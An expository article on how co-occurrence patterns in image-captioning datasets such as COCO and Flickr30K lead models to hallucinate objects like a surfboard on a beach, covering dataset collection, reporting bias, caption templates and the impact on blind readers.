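# Spurious Regularities in Image-Captioning Datasets and How Models Exploit Them

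## What a captioning shortcut is

An image-captioning model takes an image and writes a sentence or a paragraph describing it. It learns to do this from photographs that people have already described. Some things often appear together in those photographs, such as surfboards and beaches, or forks and plates of food. A model that has learned these pairings can write a plausible caption while relying very little on the image itself, and it sometimes names something that isn't there.

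### How a model writes a caption

Most captioning models have two parts. An image encoder turns the pixels into features, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture contains. A language decoder turns the features into a caption, one word at a time. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) described an early model of this kind. Its encoder was a convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition network, first trained to sort pictures into categories. Its decoder was a recurrent network, which updates a memory after every word. The decoder received the image features once, at the start. At each step it gave every word in its dictionary a probability, and the chosen word became the input to the next step. The sentence ended when the decoder produced a special stop word.

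During training the model receives an image I together with a caption S that a person wrote, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise

log p(S | I) = Σₜ log p(Sₜ | I, S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁),

which adds up, over the words of the caption, the log-probability of the right word given the image and the words before it. The formula does not distinguish between those two sources. If nearly every training caption that begins "a man riding a wave on a" goes on with "surfboard", the decoder can score almost perfectly on that last word without any help from the image.

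Later designs gave the decoder better access to the image. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) introduced attention to captioning, a mechanism that weights some parts of the image more heavily than others as the decoder generates the caption.

Two datasets supplied much of the training data for these models. COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) presented in *Microsoft COCO*, has 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, chosen to show common objects in their natural surroundings. Workers marked 2.5 million objects of 91 types in these photographs, and annotators wrote five captions for each image in the captioning set. Flickr30K has about 30,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, also with five captions each.

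Vinyals and colleagues considered the captions in both "relatively visual and unbiased". Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019), in *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, were more critical of such datasets. Researchers usually collect training and test images in the same way, so both sets share the same patterns, and a model can do well on the test by memorising those patterns.

Most captions now come from multimodal models, which are large language models that also accept images. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes the usual construction, in which image features enter the language model as extra input and training aligns them with text features. The small models of 2015 to 2020 learned their English largely from image captions, and the good caption datasets of the time had fewer than 100,000 training images. A multimodal model is trained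 on enormous amounts of text before it is given any images, so it also learns which things tend to go together from sources far outside any caption dataset. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) attributes part of these models' errors to patterns inherited from the language model. A finding about a 2018 captioning model therefore needs retesting before it is applied to a current one.

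### The surfboard on the beach

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a man on a beach without a surfboard. One model captioned it "A man standing on a beach holding a surfboard", and another captioned it "A man standing on top of a sandy beach".

Beaches and surfboards appear together in many photographs, and the two words appear together in many captions. This co-occurrence is a spurious regularity: it holds in the training data, but it does not guarantee that any particular beach has a surfboard on it. Suppose a model has turned the pattern into a rule, so that sand and sea push up the probability of "surfboard" whether or not one is visible. That rule is a shortcut. When the model names the absent surfboard, the error is an object hallucination. (Researchers class a wrong colour or a wrong position separately, as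 attribute and relation hallucinations.)

A shortcut can produce a correct caption, as when someone on the beach is in fact holding a surfboard, and this makes it hard to notice. A hallucination can also have another cause, since the encoder may have misclassified a folded windbreak as a board. Rohrbach and colleagues named both this sort of misclassification and over-reliance on familiar word sequences as the most likely causes. Their one beach photograph is not enough to tell which of the two caused the error. By their CHAIR metric, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions from the models they tested on COCO named at least one absent object.

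### Shortcut learning in general

Captioning shortcuts are one case of a wider problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. As an example, they trained a simple neural network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other places, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

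At least three rules fit those training pictures equally well: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data marks shape as the intended rule. An ordinary test set can't distinguish the rules either, because its pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures and all three rules work on them. Only a test in which the regularity no longer holds, called an out-of-distribution test, can separate them.

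It is less clear why a network settles on the wrong rule. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn whatever is easiest, and that the usual training objective, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works. Captioning models train on the same kind of objective, applied word by word. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that larger datasets alone do not solve the problem, because systematic patterns, such as cows mostly standing on grass, persist however many photographs one collects.

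The article surveys and interprets other people's experiments, most of them on image classifiers rather than captioning models. It gives good reason to suspect shortcuts in captioning, but finding out whether a given model uses one requires testing that model.

### A criterion for genuine perception

Two examples in that survey show that such a test has to cover both objects the model misses and objects it wrongly adds. Image classifiers failed to recognise a cow on a beach because cows are rare there. A network could also label a green hillside, a typical setting for sheep, as a herd of grazing sheep when there were no animals on it.

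A two-part working criterion follows from these. If someone removes the object but keeps the scene, the caption should stop naming the object. If someone alters the scene but keeps the object, what the caption says about the object should stay the same. The surfboard example shows how this criterion distinguishes two models that look alike on ordinary photographs.

| Photograph | Model that relies on the surfboard | Model that relies on the beach |
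|---|---|---|
| Beach with a surfboard | names it | names it |
| Beach without a surfboard | does not name it | names it |
| Car park with a surfboard | names it | does not name it |
| Car park without a surfboard | does not name it | does not name it |

Ordinary datasets consist mostly of photographs like those in the first and last rows, where the two models agree. Images like those in the middle rows are rare in everyday photography, so researchers have to search for them or make them by editing existing ones.

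A model needs to pass both parts. One that wrote "surfboard" under every picture would pass any change of scene and fail only when the board was removed. A model that wrote "surfboard" only when it detected both a board and a beach would pass the removal test but fail when the board was in the car park.

Omissions are ambiguous because a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list everything in view. If a caption of the car park leaves out the surfboard, the model may have missed the board, or there may have been more important things to mention. Asking the model directly, "Is there a surfboard in this picture?", removes some of that doubt.

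### Is context not evidence too?

One can object that this is too strict, because a beach really is evidence of surfboards. People recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, and some things are hardly visible without background knowledge. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) calls these latent entities and gives the example of a disease in a chest X-ray, which a reader has to infer. Kafle and colleagues warn that throwing away the information in natural distributions may be counterproductive, and prefer evaluations that compensate for it.

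The objection is right about good reasoning, and an example with invented figures shows its limits. Suppose surfboards appear in 30% of beach photographs and 1% of street photographs, and a blurred white shape is ten times more likely to appear in a picture with a surfboard than in one without. By Bayes' rule, the shape makes a surfboard 81% probable on the beach and only 9% probable in the street. It is reasonable for the setting to make that difference. Now suppose the beach photograph is sharp and shows the man's empty hands and bare sand all around him, a view fifty times more likely without a surfboard than with one. The probability drops below 1%, although the setting is still a beach. Context should decide doubtful cases but should not override a clear view, so the second part of the criterion, a stable claim across scenes, applies to objects in plain view and not to blurred shapes.

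People seem to come closer to this standard than the networks surveyed by Geirhos and colleagues, who note that context influences human recognition but that missing context impairs it much less.

The objection justifies using context, but even a sensible inference from context becomes an error in two situations. The first is when a caption presents the inference as an observation. Readers will take "a man holding a surfboard" as a report of what the photograph shows, whereas "a beach, probably popular with surfers" would use the same background knowledge without misleading anyone. Hwang, Heo and colleagues, in *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, use the term "perceptual hallucination" for cases where a model presents information as if it had perceived it, although the visual evidence is absent or damaged. They study it in documents, with 2,671 pairs of original and damaged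 images. The second situation is a change of setting. The 30% in the example describes one collection of photographs, and on a beach where nobody surfs, the same habit produces mostly false captions.

### Readers who cannot check the picture

Blind and low-vision readers are among the people captioning is supposed to help most, but they often have only the caption, so they can't catch a mistake by looking at the photograph as a sighted reader can.

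MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with machine-written captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers had warned the participants that some captions would be wrong, but the participants mostly believed the captions anyway and invented details to make them fit the tweets. One tweet from Hillary Clinton, about proving wrong those who think the best days are past, had a picture of her walking onto a stage. The captioning system described it as a man doing a skateboard trick at night, with a disclaimer of low confidence. One participant made sense of this by imagining an older man on the skateboard.

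In a follow-up experiment, 100 blind and visually impaired people trusted captions slightly more when the captions suited the tweet's text (2.0 against 1.9 on a three-point scale). For a test picture of an alligator crossing a golf course, the system's caption was a horse standing on a lush green field, with 98% confidence. MacLeod and colleagues did not investigate why, but the error resembles the captioning of sheep on an empty hillside.

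Those captions came from the technology of a decade ago. Multimodal models write longer and more fluent descriptions, but Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) point out in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* that fabricated content remains hard to detect without sight. In one of their examples, a model describes an empty picture frame as containing a family picture. One way blind users catch errors is by noticing what seems out of place. Earlier research that the paper reviews found that users recognise an accordion in a kitchen scene as a mistake. Errors from shortcuts escape this check almost by definition, because the model adds an object that the reader would expect.

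Chen and colleagues tried another remedy with 15 blind and low-vision participants. Their system collected nine descriptions of each image, three from each of three models, and pointed out where they differed. Participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as they did with a single description. But the method depends on differences between descriptions, and if all three models have learned the same regularity, all nine descriptions may include the same absent object.

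Meanwhile, users' trust has gone up. For *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 20 blind and low-vision people use an application built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks. In a first sample of 60 diary entries from six of them, average trust was 3.75 out of 5, and some participants relied on the application for advice about medication doses. The same group's earlier study of older tools had found users frequently sceptical. The later report on the diary study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), rated the initial image descriptions 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy but found hallucinations in 22% of answers to follow-up questions. That figure covers every kind of hallucination, so the share due to shortcuts is unknown, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model.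 But *VIABench* (2026), a video benchmark collected from blind people, still lists hallucination among the major obstacles for newer systems. Closed commercial models generally resisted it much better than open ones, which failed badly when a user's question did not match the scene.

Wording can help a little. In MacLeod and colleagues' experiment, captions that stressed the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong") reduced people's trust in captions that did not fit the tweet, without changing their trust in those that did. *Sighted by Default* (2025) goes further, recommending that assistants for blind users limit their output to what the visual evidence can support and disclose their uncertainty about the rest.

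## How photographs are chosen and which scenes they repeat

A captioning model can learn to expect surfboards on beaches only if its training photographs repeatedly show that scene. People first decide what to photograph and upload, and researchers then decide which uploads to put in a dataset. "Microsoft COCO: Common Objects in Context" describes the researchers' selection in some detail.

### How the COCO team collected photographs

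Lin and colleagues first compiled a list of objects from the categories of PASCAL VOC, an earlier dataset, common words for visible things, and the names children aged four to eight gave when asked to name every object they could see indoors and outdoors. The researchers voted on the resulting 272 candidates, dropped those for which 5,000 examples would have been hard to find, and kept 91.

Next came the photographs. A web search for "bike" mostly returns bicycles in profile, unobstructed and near the centre of the picture. Lin and colleagues call such pictures iconic. They wanted most of COCO to be non-iconic, with several objects in view, some of them small, partly hidden or off to one side. They proceeded as follows:

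1. They took their pictures from Flickr, where amateurs upload photographs with keywords, because it has fewer iconic images.
2. They searched for two objects at once, such as "dog + car", since a search for "dog" alone tends to return large, centred dogs. The results often contained several other kinds of object as well.
3. They also searched for an object together with a scene, using 40 scene terms. Half were indoor terms, such as kitchen and bathroom, and half were outdoor terms, such as street and beach.
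4. They downloaded at most five photographs that one photographer had taken within a short time.
5. Crowd workers looked through grids of 128 candidates and removed the iconic and invalid ones. For objects that rarely appeared with others, the team searched for the object alone and relied on this filter.

The method achieved its purpose. COCO images contain an average of 3.5 object categories and 7.7 individual objects. Only about 10% show a single category, compared with more than 60% in PASCAL VOC and ImageNet (a large image-classification dataset). Lin and colleagues also tested an object detector trained on PASCAL VOC, which had an average precision of 29.6 on PASCAL VOC and 16.9 on COCO. The same detector trained on COCO scored 26.8 and 19.1, so its precision fell less from PASCAL VOC to COCO.

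The limit of five photographs stops one person's day at the seaside from filling the dataset, but it does not prevent repetition when a thousand people each take the same kind of seaside picture.

### Counting how often two things appear together

Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show a beach, 300 show a surfboard and 270 show both. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Surfboard | No surfboard | Total |
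|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |
| No beach | 30 | 8,970 | 9,000 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Three figures describe the pairing. The first two are conditional probabilities, the share of photographs with one thing that also have the other:

P(surfboard | beach) = 270 / 1,000 = 27%

P(beach | surfboard) = 270 / 300 = 90%

The third is lift, which compares the number of joint appearances with the number one would expect if the two things were unrelated:

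lift = P(beach and surfboard) / (P(beach) × P(surfboard)) = 0.027 / (0.1 × 0.03) = 9

Of the 300 surfboard photographs, 270 show a beach. If surfboards were no more common on beaches than elsewhere, only 30 (10%) would show one.

The conditional probabilities differ because beaches are more common than surfboards, so the same 270 photographs make up a smaller share of the beach photographs than of the surfboard photographs. A model that wrote "beach" whenever it detected a surfboard would be wrong in 30 of 300 cases, but if it wrote "surfboard" whenever it detected a beach, it would be wrong in 730 of 1,000. Lift doesn't reflect this difference because it is the same in both directions.

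Counts of pairs can understate what a model could learn from a whole scene. With the probability of a surfboard at 27%, a model given only the fact that the scene is a beach would do better to leave the surfboard out. But a photograph usually offers more clues. If 200 of the beach photographs show someone in a wetsuit, and 180 of those include a surfboard, then the beach and the wetsuit together make a surfboard 90% probable. Lift also becomes unreliable for rare objects. An object that appears in just two photographs, both of beaches, has a lift of 10, which is higher than the surfboard's.

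COCO's labels are well suited to counting how often two kinds of object appear together. Eight workers checked each image for every category, and one worker's mark was enough to record an object as present, subject to later checks. Lin and colleagues estimate that this caught over 99% of the categories present, but their published statistics give averages per image rather than counts for each pair. The labels also don't identify beaches, because the team labelled only things with clear boundaries, such as chairs and people, and left out sky, grass and streets. Anyone counting surfboards on COCO's beaches has to identify the beaches with a scene classifier or from the captions, whose writers mention only some of what they see.

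In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) cite REVISE among the tools that can locate imbalances in how a dataset represents objects. They add that such tools often need human labels, which the largest datasets lack.

### What the pair searches may have added

The COCO team searched for pairs of objects, which reduced the bias towards isolated, centred objects but may have introduced a bias towards objects shown with things they usually appear with. This second bias is an inference from the method, and Lin and colleagues did not measure it.

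Suppose the invented collection started with 9,800 photographs, of which 800 showed a beach, 100 a surfboard and 70 both. A researcher then searches for "beach + surfboard" and adds 200 photographs that show the two together, which gives the totals in the table. The share of beach photographs with a surfboard rises from 8.75% to 27%, but lift rises only from 8.6 to 9, so someone who tracked only lift would miss the change.

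If the researcher had instead added 200 photographs of surfboards in streets, the share of surfboard photographs that show a beach would have dropped from 70% to 23%, and the share of beach photographs that show a surfboard would have stayed at 8.75%.

How typical the collected scenes are depends on which pairs the researchers search for. For COCO, Lin and colleagues picked 40 scene terms from a longer list because those scenes often occurred with the objects they wanted, which favours typical pairings. The effect of their searches for two objects is harder to judge. "Dog + car" is not an especially typical combination, and searches like it may have brought in some unusual scenes. Comparing pair counts in COCO with those in a random sample of Flickr photographs from the same years could settle the question.

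### What people upload

The closest thing to such a sample is YFCC100M (YFCC), a set of 99.2 million images and 800,000 videos that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (Krell, Bernd and colleagues, 2017) reports that it is skewed towards the United States and, to a lesser degree, Europe. People photograph tourist destinations more than other places, and some users contributed far more pictures than others.

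Zeng and colleagues studied what distinguishes YFCC from two collections gathered from web pages, CC12M and DataComp-1B. They trained a classifier on a million images from each, and it correctly identified which collection a new image came from 82.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. They then reduced the images to simpler forms to see which kinds of information distinguished the collections. Accuracy was 73.2% with only the outlines of objects, 61.9% with only labelled boxes around objects, and 48.5% with only the average colour of the whole picture.

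YFCC images had the greatest variety of objects per picture, and the collection's most typical objects included traffic lights, clock towers and telephone poles. Summaries of the image descriptions described outdoor scenes and people doing things together, such as playing music or sport. Zeng and colleagues think this is probably because Flickr users often share personal photographs, landscapes and social occasions.

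This part of the evidence is somewhat circular, because the descriptions came from LLaVA 1.5, a multimodal model, and the object labels came from other trained models. If these models tend to name objects that are typical of a scene, whether or not they are present, YFCC will look more regular than it is. The results for outlines and average colour mostly avoid this problem, but they provide much less information about what is in the pictures.

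Crowd workers also found mostly outdoor scenes when they examined 16,000 Flickr photographs from four African and four European countries for *Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023). They judged about 78% of the African and 79% of the European pictures to be outdoors, and about 90% of both to be in public places. The researchers had found the photographs by searching for country names, which probably brought in more landmarks and landscapes than searching for objects such as spoons would have. Even so, they warn that such a collection has too few pictures of household objects for some purposes.

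COCO's photographs all come from Flickr too. If the team had chosen them at random, the dataset would probably have had the same shortage of interiors. The 20 indoor scene terms must have made up for some of that shortage.

### Who takes the photographs, and where

Sierra Leone and Switzerland have similar populations (8.3 and 8.75 million), but Naggita and colleagues found 7,303 geotagged Flickr images for Sierra Leone and 129,518 for Switzerland, about 18 times as many.

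The mix of local and foreign photographers also differed between countries. In a sample of 2,000 images per country, foreigners took about 2.7 times as many photographs as locals in Sierra Leone and more than four times as many in Djibouti. Locals took more in Switzerland, Finland and Cyprus. The contrast is less clear in the full collection, where foreigners outnumbered locals by 39% in Switzerland and by 329% in Sierra Leone. These figures rely on the locations that Flickr users state in their profiles, so an emigrant visiting home counts as a foreigner.

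This matters for co-occurrence because visitors and residents photograph different things. A visitor is more likely to photograph a market or a national park than a kitchen or an office. If most pictures of a country come from visitors, a model trained on them may learn which objects go together in the places visitors go, and very little about ordinary rooms. (Who appears in the pictures is uneven too: Naggita and colleagues cite earlier research that found COCO skewed towards men and lighter-skinned people.)

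The same researchers also found that when they searched for the keyword "Chad", only 5% of the geotagged images returned were from Chad, and 55% were from the United States, presumably because Chad is also a man's name. COCO's searches also depended on user-written text, which is one reason its team needed people to check the results.

### Camera settings and dates

Digital cameras usually record their settings in the image file. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) examined these records in 13 common datasets. Depending on the dataset, 50 to 80% of the images were taken with automatic settings. The overall figure was 72%, which includes modes where the photographer sets one value, such as the aperture, and the camera works out the exposure. Automatic exposure mostly avoids pictures that are too dark or too bright, and the recorded values suggest that people took most of the photographs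 in well-lit places.

These figures describe some datasets much better than others. Only 3.3% of all the images still had the full record, compared with 41.8% of COCO's and 61.6% of those in a 15-million-image version of YFCC. Very few images in collections gathered from across the web still had it.

Most of the dated COCO and ImageNet photographs are about a decade old. ImageNet's pictures of phones mostly show flip phones and models with keyboards, and classifiers trained on them often labelled modern smartphones as iPods. Pairings go out of date in the same way, so a model that learns from COCO what people hold or have on their desks learns what was common in the early 2010s.

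To see how much camera settings matter, Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed 100 simple tabletop scenes, each with two to five objects of one kind, under hundreds of combinations of settings. They asked 13 open multimodal models and 43 people what the objects were and how many there were. At the best exposure, people averaged 89% correct, and the best of the leading models reached 80%. On nearly black images, people dropped to chance, while the models' accuracy fell less. When an image was too dark to make out, many participants said they could not answer. Some models did too, but not consistently, and most gave longer answers to badly exposed images than to well-exposed ones. This is worrying for captioning because the models produce more text when there is less visual evidence. However, the models were small and dated from around 2024, and the participants saw each image for only a fifth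 of a second.

### Viewpoint and framing

People also tend to photograph an object from the front, in the middle of the frame and from fairly close up. *Objaverse* (2022), which presents a large collection of 3D models, notes that few people would crouch on the floor behind a television to photograph it.

In ImageNet, almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier is a centred close-up of the dog's face. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) call this kind of regularity photographer's bias. They moved or resized each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by a single pixel and gave the original and changed versions to six image classifiers. In some set-ups, the classifier's answer changed in up to 30% of cases, although no person could see the difference between the pictures.

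A one-pixel shift changed the classifiers' answers nearly 30% of the time for the least typical images, but almost never for images that closely resembled others in the training set. The classifiers had been trained on randomly shifted and resized crops, which should have taught them to ignore such changes, but they learned to do so only for pictures framed in the usual way. The design of the networks partly caused the problem, because they discard some of the image's detail between layers. Blurring the image features before that step reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

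Rotation causes larger errors. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, against a plain background. The classifier Inception-v3 recognised 83% of them in ordinary views. With random positions and rotations, it was right about 3% of the time for the median object. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees was sometimes enough to cause an error. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on COCO, also got 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified wrong, so training on COCO's more varied photographs had offered only limited protection.

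The 97% failure rate is for objects in random poses and does not apply to everyday photographs. These poses include buses lying on their roofs and objects far in the distance. People rarely photograph such scenes, which is also why the classifier's training data included so few of them.

Another approach is to take new photographs that break the usual patterns. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), Barbu and colleagues did this for ObjectNet, a test set of 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of them shared with ImageNet. The accuracy of leading classifiers was 40 to 45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Unusual viewpoints explain only part of this drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the original test for showing classifiers whole cluttered scenes when they were built to name a single object. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency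 Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), Borji found that much of the drop came from the backgrounds, and that classifiers did substantially better when he showed them the object alone. The apparent trouble with odd viewpoints was therefore partly trouble with unfamiliar backgrounds, which break the same kind of regularity as the one between surfboards and beaches.

*Objaverse* later removed background cues by rendering each object on a plain background from 12 random orientations. It compared how often a model recognised an object in a random view with how often it recognised the object in at least one of the 12. The second rate was much higher, so the models could recognise many of these objects but failed when the angle was unusual.

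All of these experiments tested models that assign labels rather than write captions, and the oldest results come from networks that are now long out of date. Kotseruba and Tsotsos included newer multimodal models, but they deliberately photographed objects in their usual poses. The experiments do establish that photographers leave out most of the ways an object can look. An object at an odd angle is therefore likely to give a captioning model weak visual evidence, leaving the surrounding scene with more influence on the choice of words.

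### Do web-scale collections remove the skew?

Multimodal models usually learn from collections far larger than COCO or YFCC. Collections taken from the whole web do not depend on one website's users or on 40 scene terms, but they still repeat certain kinds of images. Zeng and colleagues found many indoor scenes with tables and chairs in CC12M. In DataComp, they found many products on plain backgrounds, as well as logos and other digital graphics.

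They attribute part of this to the filters. DataComp's makers kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which often show one object on its own, the kind of iconic picture the COCO team had tried to avoid. They also kept images that matched their text well according to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with words, and this favours pictures with writing in them. The resulting dataset had the fewest different objects per image of the three collections.

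Product pictures would weaken the link between surfboards and beaches, but would do little to stop a model from writing "surfboard" when it sees sand and sea. If 300 catalogue photographs of surfboards on white backgrounds were added to the invented collection, the share of surfboard photographs that show a beach would fall from 90% to 45%, and lift would fall from 9 to 4.6. The share of beach photographs with a surfboard would stay at 27%, because no beaches were added, so sand and sea would be as reliable a cue as before. Adding 1,000 photographs of beaches without surfboards would weaken that cue, halving the share to 13.5%.

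A larger collection does help in some ways. In the *SNAP* tests, every image classifier that scored above 80% had trained on at least 400 million images, and one trained on two billion remained over 70% accurate on pictures that were almost entirely black or white. Only models trained on such large collections, and not retrained on ImageNet, recognised modern phones. A larger collection also contains more exceptions. If the invented collection grew a thousandfold with the same proportions, P(surfboard | beach) would still be 27%, but there would be 30,000 pictures of surfboards away from beaches instead of 30. A model could learn from those what a surfboard looks like in other places, if its training rewarded doing so.

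Zeng and colleagues' experiment detects only differences between collections, so it cannot show how much of the surfboard problem remains. If all three collections show surfboards mostly on beaches, that pattern would not help the classifier tell them apart. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that web-scale collections have lost some of Flickr's skews and gained others. Researchers would need a direct count of the regularities that these collections share with Flickr, which are the ones most likely to come from the world itself.

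Generated images can reproduce the skew in the photographs used to train the generator. Zeng and colleagues trained an image generator on each collection separately, then used a classifier to identify which collection each generated picture came from. The classifier was correct 77.6% of the time, close to the 82.0% for real photographs. A developer who adds generated pictures to a training set may therefore add more of the scenes it already repeats.

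## Why captions fall into stock sentences

People rarely write identical captions for training photographs, but they tend to mention and leave out the same kinds of things, and to guess at some of what they can't see. Early captioning models trained on these captions produced a much smaller set of sentences, which they reused for many pictures.

### The instructions to COCO's annotators

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, describe how they collected just over a million captions through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a photograph, a text box and seven instructions, which amounted to the following:

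- Describe all the important parts of the scene.
- Do not begin with "There is".
- Leave out unimportant details.
- Leave out what might have happened earlier or might happen later.
- Leave out what a person might say.
- Do not give people proper names.
- Write at least eight words.

The instructions did not mention who would read the captions or why, so workers had to decide for themselves what was important. *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020) criticises crowdsourced captioning in general for this omission and gives it as one reason people describe the same image so differently. Some later projects gave more specific instructions. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) reproduces the guidelines for XM3600, another caption dataset, which instructed annotators to imagine describing the image to a visually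 impaired friend.

The eight-word minimum may have encouraged padding. Adding "on a surfboard" to the five-word caption "A man riding a wave" brings it to exactly eight words but tells a reader little more. This is a guess about the workers' behaviour, and it can't explain much on its own, since COCO captions average about 11 words.

### What people leave out

How often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. This mismatch is called reporting bias. For example, the phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe" because breathing is too obvious to mention.

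In *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research*, Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues (2015) made a rough estimate of how much captions leave out, using 500 Flickr photographs in which workers had labelled the objects in detail. The photographs contained an average of 8.04 main objects, and each caption mentioned an average of 2.7.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain such omissions with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, such as giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who sees a cat and a dog has no reason to add that there are no parrots. To test how much the instructions affect what people leave out, the researchers had people caption 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. One set was COCO's own. Two came from the training data of multimodal models (LLaVA-1.5's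 data and the PixMo dataset), and both asked for the number and position of objects. The researchers wrote the fourth, which also asked for absent things and for what came before or after. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind of information.

| Information in the caption | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
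| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

With only 100 captions for each set of instructions, small differences mean little, but the jump in negation from 2% to 52% is large. People can describe what is missing from a picture, but they rarely do unless asked. Requiring longer captions didn't have the same effect, since people mostly wrote more of what they already tended to include.

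The shortage of negation matters for the surfboard problem. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only about 0.1% of COCO's captions contain a real negation. In the invented collection from the previous section, 730 of 1,000 beach photographs had no surfboard, and hardly any of their captions would mention its absence. A model can learn something from captions that don't mention surfboards, but the omission is ambiguous because captions also leave out most of the objects that are present.

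### What people add

People also write things that the photograph does not show. The creators of Flickr8K, a smaller dataset that became part of Flickr30K, believed that their captions contained only information from the image, because the annotators knew nothing else about it. Van Miltenburg (2016) disputed this in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*. In one of his examples, a blond young woman and a bald man with crossed arms stand looking at each other. Three of the five captions describe a boss or manager talking to a worker, a fourth describes employees talking about work, and only the fifth keeps to what is visible.

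Researchers collect five captions per image partly to balance out individual oddities. That works if the annotators' guesses differ, but here several of them made much the same guess, so a model would learn the story of the boss and the worker as the majority view. (Captions also contain guesses about gender, which a later section covers.)

Van Miltenburg sorted the unwarranted inferences he found into six groups:

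| What the annotator guessed | Example |
|---|---|
| Activity | a manager discussing job performance |
| Ethnicity | "African-American" for a dark-skinned person, wherever the picture was taken |
| Event | people sitting in a gym "watching a game" |
| Goal | a man fastening a climbing harness "in order to have some fun" |
| Relation | older people near children described as their parents |
| Status or occupation | a man in a workshop described as a graphics designer |

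The gym example is closest to the surfboard on the beach. The event could have been anything, but people associate gyms with sport, so the annotators assumed it was a game. A model that makes the same inference is copying its training captions, and a test that compares its caption with the annotators' captions will count the inference as correct.

Van Miltenburg also looked at when annotators mention ethnicity. A search for phrases such as "white baby" and "Asian baby" found an ethnic label for 5 of the 504 white babies pictured in Flickr30K (1%), 3 of the 66 Asian babies (5%) and 4 of the 36 black babies (11%). The numbers are small, but they suggest that annotators treated white as the default.

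He found most of his examples by browsing, so the study doesn't establish how common such guesses are. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) also reports them throughout a set of Dutch and German captions, especially the assumption that a woman with an infant is the mother. In one case, workers in all three languages, including English, suggested that the woman was the grandmother.

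### How often early models reused sentences

Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Language Models for Image Captioning*, compared several ways of turning the same image features into sentences. One was a recurrent model similar to *Show and Tell*. On 20,244 COCO photographs that it had not seen in training, 60.3% of its captions exactly matched a caption in the training set, compared with 4.8% of captions written by people.

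The model also gave many photographs the same caption. It produced only about 6,700 different sentences, or 33.1% of the number of photographs, compared with 99.4% for people. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) notes that Vinyals and colleagues' model also reused sentences, with up to 80% of its captions identical to training captions.

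A caption template is a sentence pattern that a model reuses for many images, such as "a man riding a wave on a surfboard" or "a laptop computer sitting on top of a desk". The recurrent model's mistakes sometimes exposed the pattern, as when it described one picture as "a bedroom with a bed and a bed" and another as "a man wearing a tie and a tie". Devlin and colleagues attributed this to the model failing to keep track of what it had already mentioned. It had started a familiar pattern with places for two objects and put the same object in both.

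### A system that can only copy

Both papers also tested a system that writes nothing of its own. It borrows a caption from the training set, as follows:

1. An image-recognition network turns the new photograph into a list of numbers, and the system finds the 90 training photographs with the most similar lists.
2. It pools their captions. With five captions each, this gives 450 candidates.
3. It compares every candidate with the others, counting the words and short phrases they share. Each candidate's score is its average overlap with the 125 captions most like it, which keeps unusual captions from affecting the result.
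4. It returns the candidate with the highest score.

In symbols, if C is the pool of candidates and M is a group of m captions from it, the system chooses

c* = argmax over c in C of [ max over M of Σ Sim(c, c′), summed over the captions c′ in M ],

where Sim measures the overlap between two captions.

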